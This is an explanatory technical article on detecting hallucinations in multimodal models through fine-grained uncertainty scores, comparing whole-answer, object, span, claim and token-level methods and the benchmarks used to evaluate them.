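# Detecting Multimodal Hallucinations with Fine-Grained Uncertainty Estimates

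## Hallucination, uncertainty and the parts of an output

A multimodal model is an AI system that handles more than one kind of data, such as images and text. Some of these models write about pictures, and others draw pictures from written instructions. Both sometimes produce things with no basis in what the user supplied. For example, a caption may mention a dog that isn't in the photo, or a drawing may show the wrong number of people. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to psychology, where it means a perception without an external stimulus. In computer vision, it first referred to something desirable, the plausible detail that a program adds when it enlarges a coarse image. It now covers any output that conflicts with the input or with established knowledge.

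An output that contains a hallucination is often correct everywhere else, so a warning about the whole output leaves the reader to recheck all of it. Fine-grained uncertainty estimation instead scores the model's uncertainty about each part of the output (a word, an object, a statement, a region of an image), in the hope that the parts with high scores are the ones with errors.

### How a model writes about an image, and how it draws one

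A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design. A visual encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers). It then adjusts each vector using all the others, so the vector for a patch of brown fur also reflects the cat around it. The language model receives these vectors along with the text of the user's request.

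It writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer t₁, …, tₙ is the product of the steps:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | image, request) = p(t₁ | image, request) × p(t₂ | t₁, image, request) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, image, request)

The program picks one token, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Every token therefore comes with a probability, and much of the work on uncertainty starts from these probabilities. The model can hallucinate because each step depends on the words so far as well as on the image. For example, after "a wooden table with a bowl of", the word "fruit" is likely whatever the photo shows.

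Image generators mostly work differently. In a diffusion model, the type behind Stable Diffusion and many similar tools, a text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors. The generator then starts from random noise, usually in a compressed version of the image, and removes a little of it at each step. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) explains that the network predicts which part of the current state is noise at every step, the prompt's vectors steer that prediction, and a decoder finally turns the cleaned-up result into pixels. A setting called the guidance scale controls the balance between faithfulness to the prompt and variety. The model never produces the word "three" or assigns a probability to a third bird, so uncertainty about a particular detail is much harder to extract than in text. Some newer generators build an image token by token, and the methods behind some commercial ones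 are not public.

### What counts as a hallucination

A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the input (the image for a VLM, the prompt for a generator), while a factuality hallucination conflicts with established knowledge. The survey by Chen and colleagues gives examples of both types for both VLMs and generators. Its object errors include a VLM calling apples peaches, a generator drawing pears when the prompt asked for peaches, and a wrong number of objects. Attribute errors concern properties such as colour and shape, as when the prompt specifies an oval clock and the image shows a triangular one. Relation errors put objects in the wrong place relative to each other, such as a computer mouse above a book instead of to its right.

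*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also includes scene text, the writing that appears inside a picture. A VLM can misread a shop sign, and an image generator can misspell one. The survey's examples of factual errors include a VLM that mistook the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids and another that called lungs with COVID-19 healthy. Factuality and faithfulness overlap here, since calling the lungs healthy contradicts both the X-ray and medical knowledge.

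Two invented examples will serve from here on. Any number attached to them later is illustrative and comes from no experiment.

The first is a caption for a photo of a kitchen: "A cat sits on a wooden table with two chairs and a bowl of fruit." It makes four claims, a claim being a short statement that someone can check on its own:

- there is a cat on the table;
- the table is wooden;
- there are two chairs;
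- there is a bowl of fruit.

The photo bears out the cat, the table and the chairs. It contains no bowl.

The other example is text-to-image generation. The prompt is "a red bicycle against a blue door, three birds on the roof", and the picture matches it except that it shows two birds. Here the claims to check come from the prompt, and the picture may not match them. In both directions, the task is to judge each claim against an image, which is how Chen, Wang and colleagues state it.

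### Two kinds of uncertainty

In this field, uncertainty is a property of a model's probabilities or of how much its answers vary, so the term does not imply that the model feels doubt. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, as when even a perfect model of a coin can give only probabilities for heads or tails. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

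*FUSE* (2026) applies the distinction to VLMs. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the image, the text or the task. Epistemic uncertainty comes from weak knowledge, or from inputs unlike the training data, and appears as variation in the model's predictions for a fixed input. Suppose a dark shape in the corner of the kitchen could be a bag or a second cat. The uncertainty is aleatoric if the photo lacks the detail any model would need to tell which it is. If the shape is clearly a pan, but of a kind that was rare in the training data, the uncertainty is epistemic.

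Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the information available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes which overlap on one measurement can become separable when a second is added. Similarly, a brighter photo would make an unclear shape in the corner identifiable. They also point out that the source of uncertainty may not matter to someone who must answer immediately, but it does matter to someone who can decline to answer or look for more evidence. A person checking captions for errors can do both.

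In image generation, much of the uncertainty is aleatoric by design. The bicycle prompt leaves open the species of the birds, the shade of the door and nearly everything about the house. A generator can draw sparrows on one run and crows on the next without making a mistake, but if it draws three birds on one run and two on the next, it has made one. A useful score would have to distinguish such errors from the variation the prompt allows.

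### The premise, and two ways it can fail

Uncertainty-based detectors depend on the assumption that models are less certain where they hallucinate, as the survey by Chen and colleagues notes. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. It measured entropy, which grows as a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens, at the points where a VLM wrote nouns about images from AMBER, a hallucination benchmark. Mean entropy was 3.265 for 589 hallucinated nouns and 1.948 for 2,949 correct ones. The gap is sizeable, but the averages don't show how far the two groups overlap, which determines how many errors a cut-off would catch. In a test on 50 photographs, however, *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) found that entropy ranked hallucinations worse than chance.

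The premise can fail when a model is confident but wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of an image classifier that labelled one picture "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88%, and was wrong both times. In the kitchen example, the model might give "bowl" a high probability when there is no bowl in the image, because descriptions of kitchen tables so often include a bowl of fruit. The same association would cause both the mistake and the confidence. The invented bowl could then have the lowest uncertainty of the four claims, and a reader who checked only the claims with high uncertainty would miss it.

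The opposite failure is harmless uncertainty, where the score is high but the claim is correct. A model may be uncertain whether to say "sofa" or "couch", or which object to mention next, but neither bears on what is in the picture. Scores based on attention to the image have a similar problem. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each image patch contributes to a word, and a wide spread can be treated as a warning. But *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) points out that attention may spread simply because there are several of an object or because the object is large, such as a table that fills half the photo and so covers many patches.

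A detector based on uncertainty raises false alarms when the uncertainty is harmless and misses errors the model makes confidently. False alarms seem easier to reduce than misses, because better measurement can remove some of the irrelevant variation, for instance by treating synonyms as one answer. But if a model assigns the same probabilities to a real bowl and an imaginary one, no calculation on those probabilities can distinguish them, so detecting the error requires other evidence.

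### Where the question comes from

Methods for detecting hallucinations in generated images have so far nearly always relied on evidence from outside the generator. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists nine detection methods for text-to-image models, and all nine treat the generator as a black box. They pass the finished image to an object detector, a captioning model or a model that answers questions about images, and compare the result with the prompt. The two methods that cover both text-to-image and image-to-text models work in much the same way. Some of the 18 image-to-text methods in the survey use the model's attention, internal features or token probabilities, but only one is listed under uncertainty.

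Outside tools are appealing because they need not share the generator's blind spots. But they also make errors of their own, and the survey notes that the helper model's accuracy limits the accuracy of detection. It suggests that future work might bring signals from inside the generator to the text-to-image side, and it names "fine-grained uncertainty estimation" as one mechanism that could support a single framework for both directions. The survey makes this suggestion in one sentence, without a method or an experiment. It also finds that existing uncertainty-based methods need no extra training but tend to misjudge complex cases.

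### The problem in late 2026

The problem that this 2025 proposal addresses persists in newer models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with an image. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the test required four correct answers on each of the four variants, sixteen in all, their average fell to 85.8%.

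Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest causes were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). More reasoning time hardly helped on vision tasks. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort lowered its score on them by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks under the strict sixteen-answer standard.

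The 73% is not an error rate for everyday use. The test includes only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models got wrong. An AI judge sorted the errors by cause, although a second judge from another company arrived at 72%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark with different tasks, similarly attributes 53% of 8,573 visual reasoning failures to perception. When five or more models failed the same task in that benchmark, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, which makes it harder to catch one model's mistakes by asking another.

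Kelly and colleagues left out image generation, where results are more mixed. *NumBench* (2026) calls counting a persistent failure and shows five commercial generators dropping or merging objects when the prompt asks for many. *DynEval* (2026) found that counting gets worse quickly as prompts add objects and attributes. But generators now often get simple requests right. In *LogicVal* (2026), a test of whether images satisfy logical constraints, Gemini-3-Pro-Image met most of the plain counting requirements perfectly, so drawing two birds instead of three would be an unusual error for that system. It did badly when a requirement depended on a relation between objects. When every object in a certain relation to another had to have a certain property, it scored 0.2 out of 1, and GPT-Image-2 scored 0.

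The wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected also bear on the premise. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall under the strict standard came from questions that a model got right on some of its six tries and wrong on others. An uncertainty score can pick up such variation. The other half came from questions that a model failed all six times. Some of these may be confident errors, though the six wrong answers may differ from one another. The wording of the responses was a poor guide to whether they were wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody labelled the correct responses, so it is unknown whether the models hedged less when they were right.

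In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, and the same was true of 173 of the 303 counting errors. A low score for such an answer as a whole would be justified, but the reader would still have to find the wrong element.

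## Choosing what to score: whole answer, claim, object or word

A detector must score units smaller than the whole answer to show a reader which element is wrong. But smaller units are harder to extract and label, and several established methods give the whole answer a single score. How much finer scores can add depends on how well those methods work.

### One score per answer

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. A program samples several answers, and a language model sorts them into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If p(Cₖ) is the probability of group k, the score is

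semantic entropy = −Σₖ p(Cₖ) log p(Cₖ)

Suppose someone asks a VLM what is on the kitchen table, and seven of ten sampled answers mean "a cat" while three mean "a cat and a bowl of fruit". Grouping the answers by meaning gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is 0.61 using natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one. Answers that differ only in using "sofa" or "couch" go in the same group, so a choice between synonyms does not raise the score.

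The grouping treats two answers as either the same or different, with nothing in between. "A cat and a bowl of fruit" implies "a cat", but not the other way round, so the two answers count as no more alike than "a cat" and "a vase". Kernel language entropy accounts for partial overlap by giving each pair of answers a weight of 0, 1 or 2, the number of directions in which one implies the other. From these weights it computes a kernel, a matrix of similarities between answers, scaled so that its eigenvalues λᵢ sum to 1. The score is −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ, which is low when the answers largely share a meaning.

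In *VL-Uncertainty*, Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024) change the input between answers. They blur the image by increasing amounts and have a language model rephrase the question more freely as the blur increases. The score is again the entropy over groups of answers that share a meaning. They reason that neither change alters the correct answer, so a confident model should keep giving the same answer. However, heavy blur can erase a small detail, and the answers may then vary because the image no longer shows the evidence.

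P(true) needs no repeated sampling. A program shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probabilities of the two options:

P(true) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The uncertainty score is 1 − P(true). Computing it takes one extra pass through the model and requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### How well whole-answer scores work

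In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with token entropy, the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each step. They tested twelve open-weight models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. They used one benchmark twice, first asking for concise answers and then for complete ones. A language model judged whether each answer was correct.

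The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged over the twelve models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table also gives the number of passes each score needs per question, including the one that produces the answer.

| Score | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
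|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 11 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Which kind of score is worth using depends on the length of the answer. On short answers, token entropy nearly matches kernel language entropy with a fraction of the compute, provided the temperature is right. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's token probabilities before sampling. The models generated their answers at temperature 0.1, where the most likely token gets almost all the probability and entropy falls towards zero. A second pass at temperature 1, run only to measure entropy, raised AUROC on short answers from 0.62 to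 0.75. Rescaling the stored probabilities would not give the same result, because a different token at any step changes the probabilities at every later step.

The second pass gained almost nothing on long answers. Seifi and colleagues explain that the correctness of a long answer depends much less on any single token. The maximum may also come from a harmless choice of words, and a long text has many of those. Semantic entropy has trouble with short answers instead. Ten samples on the two multiple-choice benchmarks fell into only 1.4 and 2.3 groups on average, which left little variation to measure.

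P(true) did best on one-sentence answers. Such an answer usually depends on one fact, so a single true-or-false verdict can cover it. P(true) was also the only score that clearly improved with model size. Averaged over all benchmarks, its AUROC rose from 0.66 for the 2-billion-parameter models to 0.71 at 7 to 8 billion and 0.75 at 26 to 72 billion, while kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. For the largest models, P(true) was ahead on long answers too, at 0.76 against 0.72. Asking models to state their confidence worked badly, since about 81% of the readable replies gave the maximum whether the answer was right or wrong.

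An AUROC of 0.74 is of limited practical use. Suppose a system withholds its most uncertain answers until at most 20% of the rest are wrong. On long answers, the best score for this purpose, P(true), let the system answer 36% of the questions. A perfect ranking would have let it answer every question the model got right, plus enough wrong ones to reach the 20% limit. That ceiling is a / (1 − r), where a is the model's accuracy and r is the permitted error rate, which here gives 0.556 / 0.8 ≈ 0.70. A combined method, which picked a score by answer length and also flagged answers where the model declined to commit itself, beat every individual score on average but left this 36% unchanged.

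These labels are coarse because one wrong claim can make a whole answer count as incorrect, and the judge did not separate invented content from omissions or over-cautious replies. Seifi and colleagues leave identifying the unreliable part of a response for future work.

### What a flag on the answer leaves undone

Better ranking of answers would not solve that problem. Suppose each answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. All ten are right with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so about 65% of answers contain at least one error, with an average of about 1.5 wrong claims in each of those answers. Over a hundred answers, a perfect whole-answer detector would flag 65, leaving the reader to check 650 claims to find 100 errors, whereas a perfect claim detector would flag only the 100 wrong claims.

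Real captions show the same gap between the two rates. In *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight VLM, described 500 photographs in captions of about 400 tokens. The standard script for finding invented objects flagged 9.5% of object mentions, but it flagged at least one mention in 57.8% of captions.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification. Wada, Matsuda and colleagues note in *ZINA* that a model which mentions nonexistent apples may go on to describe their position relative to other objects. Errors then cluster, so fewer answers contain any, but those that do contain more. This makes a flag on the whole answer somewhat more informative, though the reader still has to find the sentence that introduced the apples.

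### Five smaller units

The kitchen caption, "A cat sits on a wooden table with two chairs and a bowl of fruit", contains tokens such as "a", "of" and "bowl", and five object mentions (cat, table, chairs, bowl and fruit). It also contains spans, or runs of consecutive words, such as "a bowl of fruit", and claims such as "there are two chairs". An image region is an area of the picture.

| Unit | What it can express | How to extract it | How to label it | How it fails |
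|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | An error in a particular word | The model already writes in tokens | Mark each word as right or wrong | Many tokens assert nothing; some errors lie in a combination of words |
| Object mention | An object that is not there | Match words against a list of object names | Compare with a list of what the photo contains | Ignores colours, counts and positions, and any object not on the list |
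| Span | Any error that sits in consecutive words | A model marks the passage | Annotators mark the passage | Annotators can reasonably choose different boundaries |
| Claim | Any statement, including counts and relations | A language model splits the text or the prompt | Judge each statement against the image | The splitter drops or distorts content |
| Image region | Where in a picture something is wrong | Cut the image into a grid or around objects | Annotators outline the faulty area | A missing object has no region |

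The choice also changes how rare errors are, and so how strongly a flag indicates one. Seifi and colleagues' models got 44% of long answers wrong. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15% to 26% of object mentions were hallucinated across six models. In one large set of captions with planted errors, about 5% of the words are wrong.

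Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct units. If 44% of units are wrong, 86% of its flags are right. That falls to 67% if 20% of units are wrong, and to 30% if 5% are. The AUROC could be the same in all three cases, so a word-level score that matches a whole-answer score on AUROC will still raise many more false alarms per error found, because a smaller share of words is wrong.

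### Object mentions and their labels

Most of the evidence in this field concerns object mentions, because a program can label them without human help. The usual tool is CHAIR, a metric that Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, built on COCO, a collection of photographs with outlines of objects from 80 categories and captions by people. The script splits a model's caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to assign words to categories, so that "player" becomes "person". A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object is present if annotators outlined it or if one of the human captions mentions it. The metric has two versions:

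CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both COCO's object outlines and its human-written captions. The outlines cover dining tables, but people also write "table" for a coffee table, and captions leave out much of what is in a photo. With only one source, the script counted too many hallucinations.

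In the kitchen caption, CHAIR counts the cat, the table, the chairs and the bowl, but not "fruit", which isn't one of its 80 categories. One of the four objects is invented, so CHAIRᵢ is 0.25. The score would be the same if the table were glass or there were only one chair, because the script doesn't check materials or numbers.

String matching also produces false labels. Wang and Lai found that 127 of the 440 hallucinations the script counted for Qwen3-VL-8B were script errors. It matched the colour orange to the fruit, reduced "seated" and "tied" to a seat and a tie, and counted the dog in "no dog". For the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, only 9 of 431 were script errors. Longer and more varied captions probably give the script more chances to go wrong, which would make the problem worse for newer models.

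A detector that rightly gives "an orange wall" a low score thus appears to miss a hallucination. This matters more as captions improve. After Wang and Lai removed the riskiest 35% of Qwen3-VL-8B's object mentions, 123 of the remaining 137 "hallucinations" were script errors. Chen, Yang and colleagues excluded "orange" from their main tests for this reason.

Missing annotations are a separate source of error. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports 1,791 chairs in COCO's validation photographs before a recheck and 2,892 afterwards. These figures overstate the harm to CHAIR, which only checks whether a photo contains a chair. Many of the missing objects stood in groups that annotators had covered with one label, and an extra chair in a photo already labelled "chair" doesn't affect the score.

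### Marking the wrong words

A detector that checks only objects would miss more than half of the errors in the VisionHall dataset, even if it judged every object correctly. Wada and colleagues built the dataset by collecting 6,854 descriptions from twelve models, covering 4,759 images, and having 211 annotators mark the wrong spans. Of the errors, 42% concern objects and 31% attributes. The rest are wrong numbers, relations, names of people or places, and misread text.

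Labels for individual words are expensive to collect, so Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, planted errors in correct text. They first created wrong answers to questions about images, for example by taking "glass" from a window to produce "glass shelf". GPT-4 then worked these answers into the text and marked the words involved. The dataset has 155,953 samples of question answering, instruction following and captioning. Human raters checked 100 samples from each of the three parts and agreed that the marked words were false in 91% of cases.

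Park and colleagues trained a small detector, HalLocalizer, to estimate the probability that each token is wrong. They measured its performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors found), with 1 as a perfect score. On captions, where 5% of the words are wrong, HalLocalizer reached 0.71, while the raw token probabilities of LLaVA, a vision-language model, reached 0.17. Both scored 0.95 on one-word answers, but over 90% of those words are wrong, so flagging nearly all of them is enough to get a high score.

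The caption result is weaker evidence against token probabilities than it looks. LLaVA had not written these captions, so its probabilities partly measured how unlikely it was to use the same wording. HalLocalizer had been trained on errors planted in the same way and may have learned to detect traces of GPT-4's editing. Separate tests are needed to find out whether a model's probabilities reveal errors in its own text.

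Datasets also differ in which words they mark as wrong. If the kitchen table were glass, HalLoc's rules would mark both "wooden" and "table", because they treat the object as part of an attribute error. VisionHall marks only the words an editor would have to replace, in this case "wooden". CHAIR would count "table" as correct. A high uncertainty score on "table" would therefore be a correct detection under HalLoc's rules but a false alarm under the other two.

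Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MHALO*, tried to make the scoring of spans more forgiving. Their benchmark has 2,155 responses with twelve types of error, about half of them responses to mathematical problems. For a predicted span P and a marked span G, they compute the overlap

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

in tokens, and count a match if it is at least 0.5. F1 is then twice the number of matches divided by the total number of predicted and marked spans. They give the example of a photo with a black shirt and white trousers which a model describes as "black pants". Annotators could mark either word. If the label is "black pants", a detector that marks "black" scores exactly 0.5 and passes. If the label is "pants", it scores 0 and fails. In the kitchen caption, marking "bowl" when the label is "a bowl of fruit" gives 0.25, which also fails, although any reader would know where to look.

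Despite these oddities, the measure correlated better with human ratings of detection quality than simple token accuracy did, averaging 0.64 against 0.36. The best general-purpose model at the time, GPT-4o, scored 40.6 out of 100. HaloDet-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that Cai and colleagues trained for the task, scored 53.8.

Newer general models have improved less than one might expect. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 2,000 of the items with slightly different matching rules. Gemini-3-Flash scored 48.6, GPT-4o 42.2 and GPT-5 only 40.2. HalluScope's own 8-billion-parameter detector scored 57.6, helped by training data from the same four sources as the test items, though without duplicates. The retrained versions of HaloDet scored at most 39.2, so the benefit of specialised training depends heavily on how it is done. Gemini-3-Flash scored below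 its average on the two subsets about natural scenes, at 43.3 and 36.5.

ZINA, the detector Wada and colleagues trained alongside VisionHall, uses two models. The first lists suspicious spans and their types, a simple program marks them in the text, and the second model reviews each mark in context. ZINA reached an F1 of 45.2 on VisionHall, against 29.4 for GPT-4o. A version in which one model did everything scored 21.9, partly because a single misplaced mark can disrupt the rest of its output. Wada and colleagues report that ZINA still tends to miss errors.

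Every detector in this test also receives a detailed human-written description of the image, which makes the task easier than it would be in real use. GPT-4o scored 27.0 without the image, almost as high as with it. The results therefore measure how well detectors compare two texts at least as much as how well they check text against an image.

Much of the difficulty seems to be in choosing which words to mark. ZINA's F1, averaged over correct and hallucinated segments, was 85.8 on the image-to-text part of the test set from Chen, Wang and colleagues, where the detector only has to judge given segments. The datasets and measures differ too much to compare this directly with 45.2, but the gap is large.

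### Claims, regions and omissions

Scoring claims avoids the problem of deciding where an error begins and ends. If a photo has three chairs, neither "two" nor "chairs" is wrong by itself, but the claim "there are two chairs" is false. A claim can also combine words from distant parts of a sentence, and it has the same form whether it comes from a caption or a prompt.

Scoring claims requires an extra step to split the text into claims. A language model usually does this, and its mistakes affect every later step. If it reduces "two chairs" to "there are chairs", no later step can find a wrong number. If it turns "a cat sits on a wooden table with a bowl of fruit" into "the cat sits with a bowl of fruit on its lap", the detector may correctly reject a claim the caption never made. Suppose the splitter preserves 90% of the errors in a text and the detector catches 80% of those. The system then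 finds 72% of the errors, but a test that starts from ready-made claims would give 80%. Cai and colleagues cite the added complexity of splitting as one reason for marking tokens directly.

Image regions are the natural unit for repairing a drawing, since an editing tool requires the location of the part to redraw, but they work poorly for finding what is missing. In the bicycle picture with two birds, both birds may be flawless, and the error is an empty stretch of roof that looks like any other.

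Captions have the same problem with omissions. A caption that leaves out the cat has no word, span or claim about it to score. Rohrbach and colleagues set omissions aside because a caption is a summary and need not list everything. That is reasonable for a caption on a holiday photo, but less so for an X-ray report that fails to mention a tumour. In image generation, the prompt lists what should be in the picture, so checking the picture against claims from the prompt does reveal a missing bird. To catch an unwanted dog that the generator added, someone must also describe the finished picture and check that description against the prompt.

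A detector that deletes suspicious mentions can also cause omissions. Wang and Lai's system queries the VLM about each object it has mentioned, combines the reply with the model's internal signals and removes the riskiest objects. Removing the riskiest 20% eliminated 79% of Qwen3-VL-8B's hallucinations, not counting script errors, and left 3.2% fewer real objects. Removing 35% eliminated 96% of the hallucinations but left 15% fewer real objects. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing 50% eliminated a third of the real objects. CHAIR does not measure this loss, so a caption's score can improve even as the caption becomes less informative.

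### Which unit for which purpose

A whole-answer score is enough when the only decision is whether to show an answer, withhold it or pass the question to a stronger model. Token entropy at temperature 1 suits answers of a few words. For longer answers from a large model, P(true) is the better default. For long answers from a small model, kernel language entropy ranks slightly better, if there is enough compute for eleven passes per question.

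Scoring object mentions suits large photo collections where the main worry is mentions of things that aren't there, as in automatic tagging of an image archive. It is also the best way to compare scoring methods with little effort, as long as someone first removes the known script errors. Results on objects don't show how well a method handles counts or spatial relations, which accounted for many of the errors Kelly and colleagues found in newer models.

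Spans are the most practical unit for correcting text because an editor can replace them directly. Their labels should follow VisionHall's rule of marking only what needs to change. Token scores are available while the model is still generating text, but they work better as input for further processing than as something to show readers, because a caption with separate warnings on "a", "bowl" and "of" would be tiresome to read.

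A system that covers both captions and generated images needs to score claims, because no other unit carries over as easily between the two. It should also record which words or part of the prompt each claim came from. This makes it possible to catch some errors in splitting text into claims, highlight the right passage for the reader, and calculate a claim's score from the scores of its words.

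## Scoring words and claims from output probabilities

A score built from a VLM's token probabilities takes almost no extra compute, because the model already calculates them. But the score can flag words where the uncertainty is harmless and miss errors the model makes confidently. Newer methods try to reduce one of these problems or the other, mostly by measuring how much a word depends on the image.

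### Two scores for a single token

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

NLL(tᵢ) = −log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, image, request)

Token entropy takes in every token v that the model could have written at that step:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Suppose a photo shows a blurry animal, and after the words "The animal is a" the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "rabbit" 0.1. With natural logarithms, which give results in nats, the NLL is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for "cat", 1.20 for "dog" and 2.30 for "rabbit". The entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90.

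Entropy is the average NLL of the possible words, weighted by their probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which word the program picks. If a random draw lands on "rabbit", the NLL rises to 2.30 while the entropy stays at 0.90. NLL is high when the chosen word was unlikely, and entropy is high when several words were likely. Both change with temperature.

### From tokens to objects and claims

Most object names and claims consist of several tokens, so a detector needs a rule for combining their scores. If the model gave the tokens of "a bowl of fruit" probabilities of 0.70, 0.40, 0.98 and 0.90, their NLLs would be 0.36, 0.92, 0.02 and 0.11.

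| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the object's name | NLL of "bowl" | 0.92 |
| Mean | (0.36 + 0.92 + 0.02 + 0.11) / 4 | 0.35 |
| Maximum | Highest of the four NLLs | 0.92 |
| Product | 1 − 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.98 × 0.90 | 0.75 |

Scoring a claim as one minus the product of its token probabilities penalises length. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a four-token claim scores 0.19 and a twenty-token claim scores 0.64. The mean negative log-likelihood (NLL) dilutes a single low-probability token in a long claim. With one token at 0.1 and the rest at 0.95, the mean is 0.61 for four tokens but only 0.16 for twenty. The maximum avoids this dilution, but a longer claim is more likely to contain a harmless token that exceeds the cut-off. If 5% of harmless tokens do so independently, the maximum wrongly flags 19% of correct four-token claims and 64% of correct twenty-token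 claims.

Even so, the maximum seems the best of these for entropy. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) scored claims in biographies written by text-only models, and in preliminary tests the maximum entropy in a claim did noticeably better than the average or the minimum. Claims are short, which may be why the maximum did well there and badly on the long answers that Seifi and colleagues scored as a whole.

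Taking only the first token makes sense for names. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls a games console a "Nintendo Wii" console, although the brand is hard to make out. The first token, "N", and the last, "console", depend on the image. The tokens between them complete a familiar name regardless of the image, so averaging them in would hide the uncertainty about the brand. For counts and colours, however, the decisive token comes before the object. If the caption mentions "two chairs" when there are three, any useful uncertainty is in the probability of "two", and a score taken from "chairs" misses it.

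### Early evidence from captions

Researchers linked these scores to hallucinated objects before today's VLMs existed. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) trained four captioning models on COCO and grouped the object words in their captions by token entropy. In all four models, the share of hallucinated objects rose with entropy. They then hand-labelled 400 captions containing verbs from each model and found a similar pattern. In their transformer, the type of network behind current VLMs, 3% of verbs with entropy up to 0.8 were unsuitable, compared with 44% of those above 4.0.

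They also separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models that do the same task. If M models give the distributions p₁, …, p_M for the next token, and p̄ is their average, then

aleatoric = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

epistemic = H(p̄) − aleatoric

If three models each give three possible words a probability of one third, the total entropy is 1.10, and all of it is aleatoric. If each model instead gives 0.98 to a different word and 0.01 to each of the other two, the average distribution is the same, and so is the total entropy. But each model's own entropy is now only 0.11, so the remaining 0.99 is epistemic and comes from disagreement between the models.

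In all four captioning models, epistemic uncertainty correlated more strongly with object hallucination (0.27 to 0.36) than aleatoric uncertainty did (0.13 to 0.30). Xiao and Wang call both correlations weak, and even 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variance. An ensemble also multiplies the computation by the number of models, which is a serious obstacle for models with billions of parameters.

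Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the idea to VLMs using a single model. Their uncertainty score for an object is the NLL of its token, and hallucinated objects mostly had high scores. Their correction system, LURE, replaces each high-NLL object with a placeholder. A second VLM, trained on captions in which GPT-3.5 had inserted errors, then uses the image to fill in or remove each placeholder. *Instruction Lens Score* (2026) still includes object-level NLL, along with entropy, among the baselines for a new detector.

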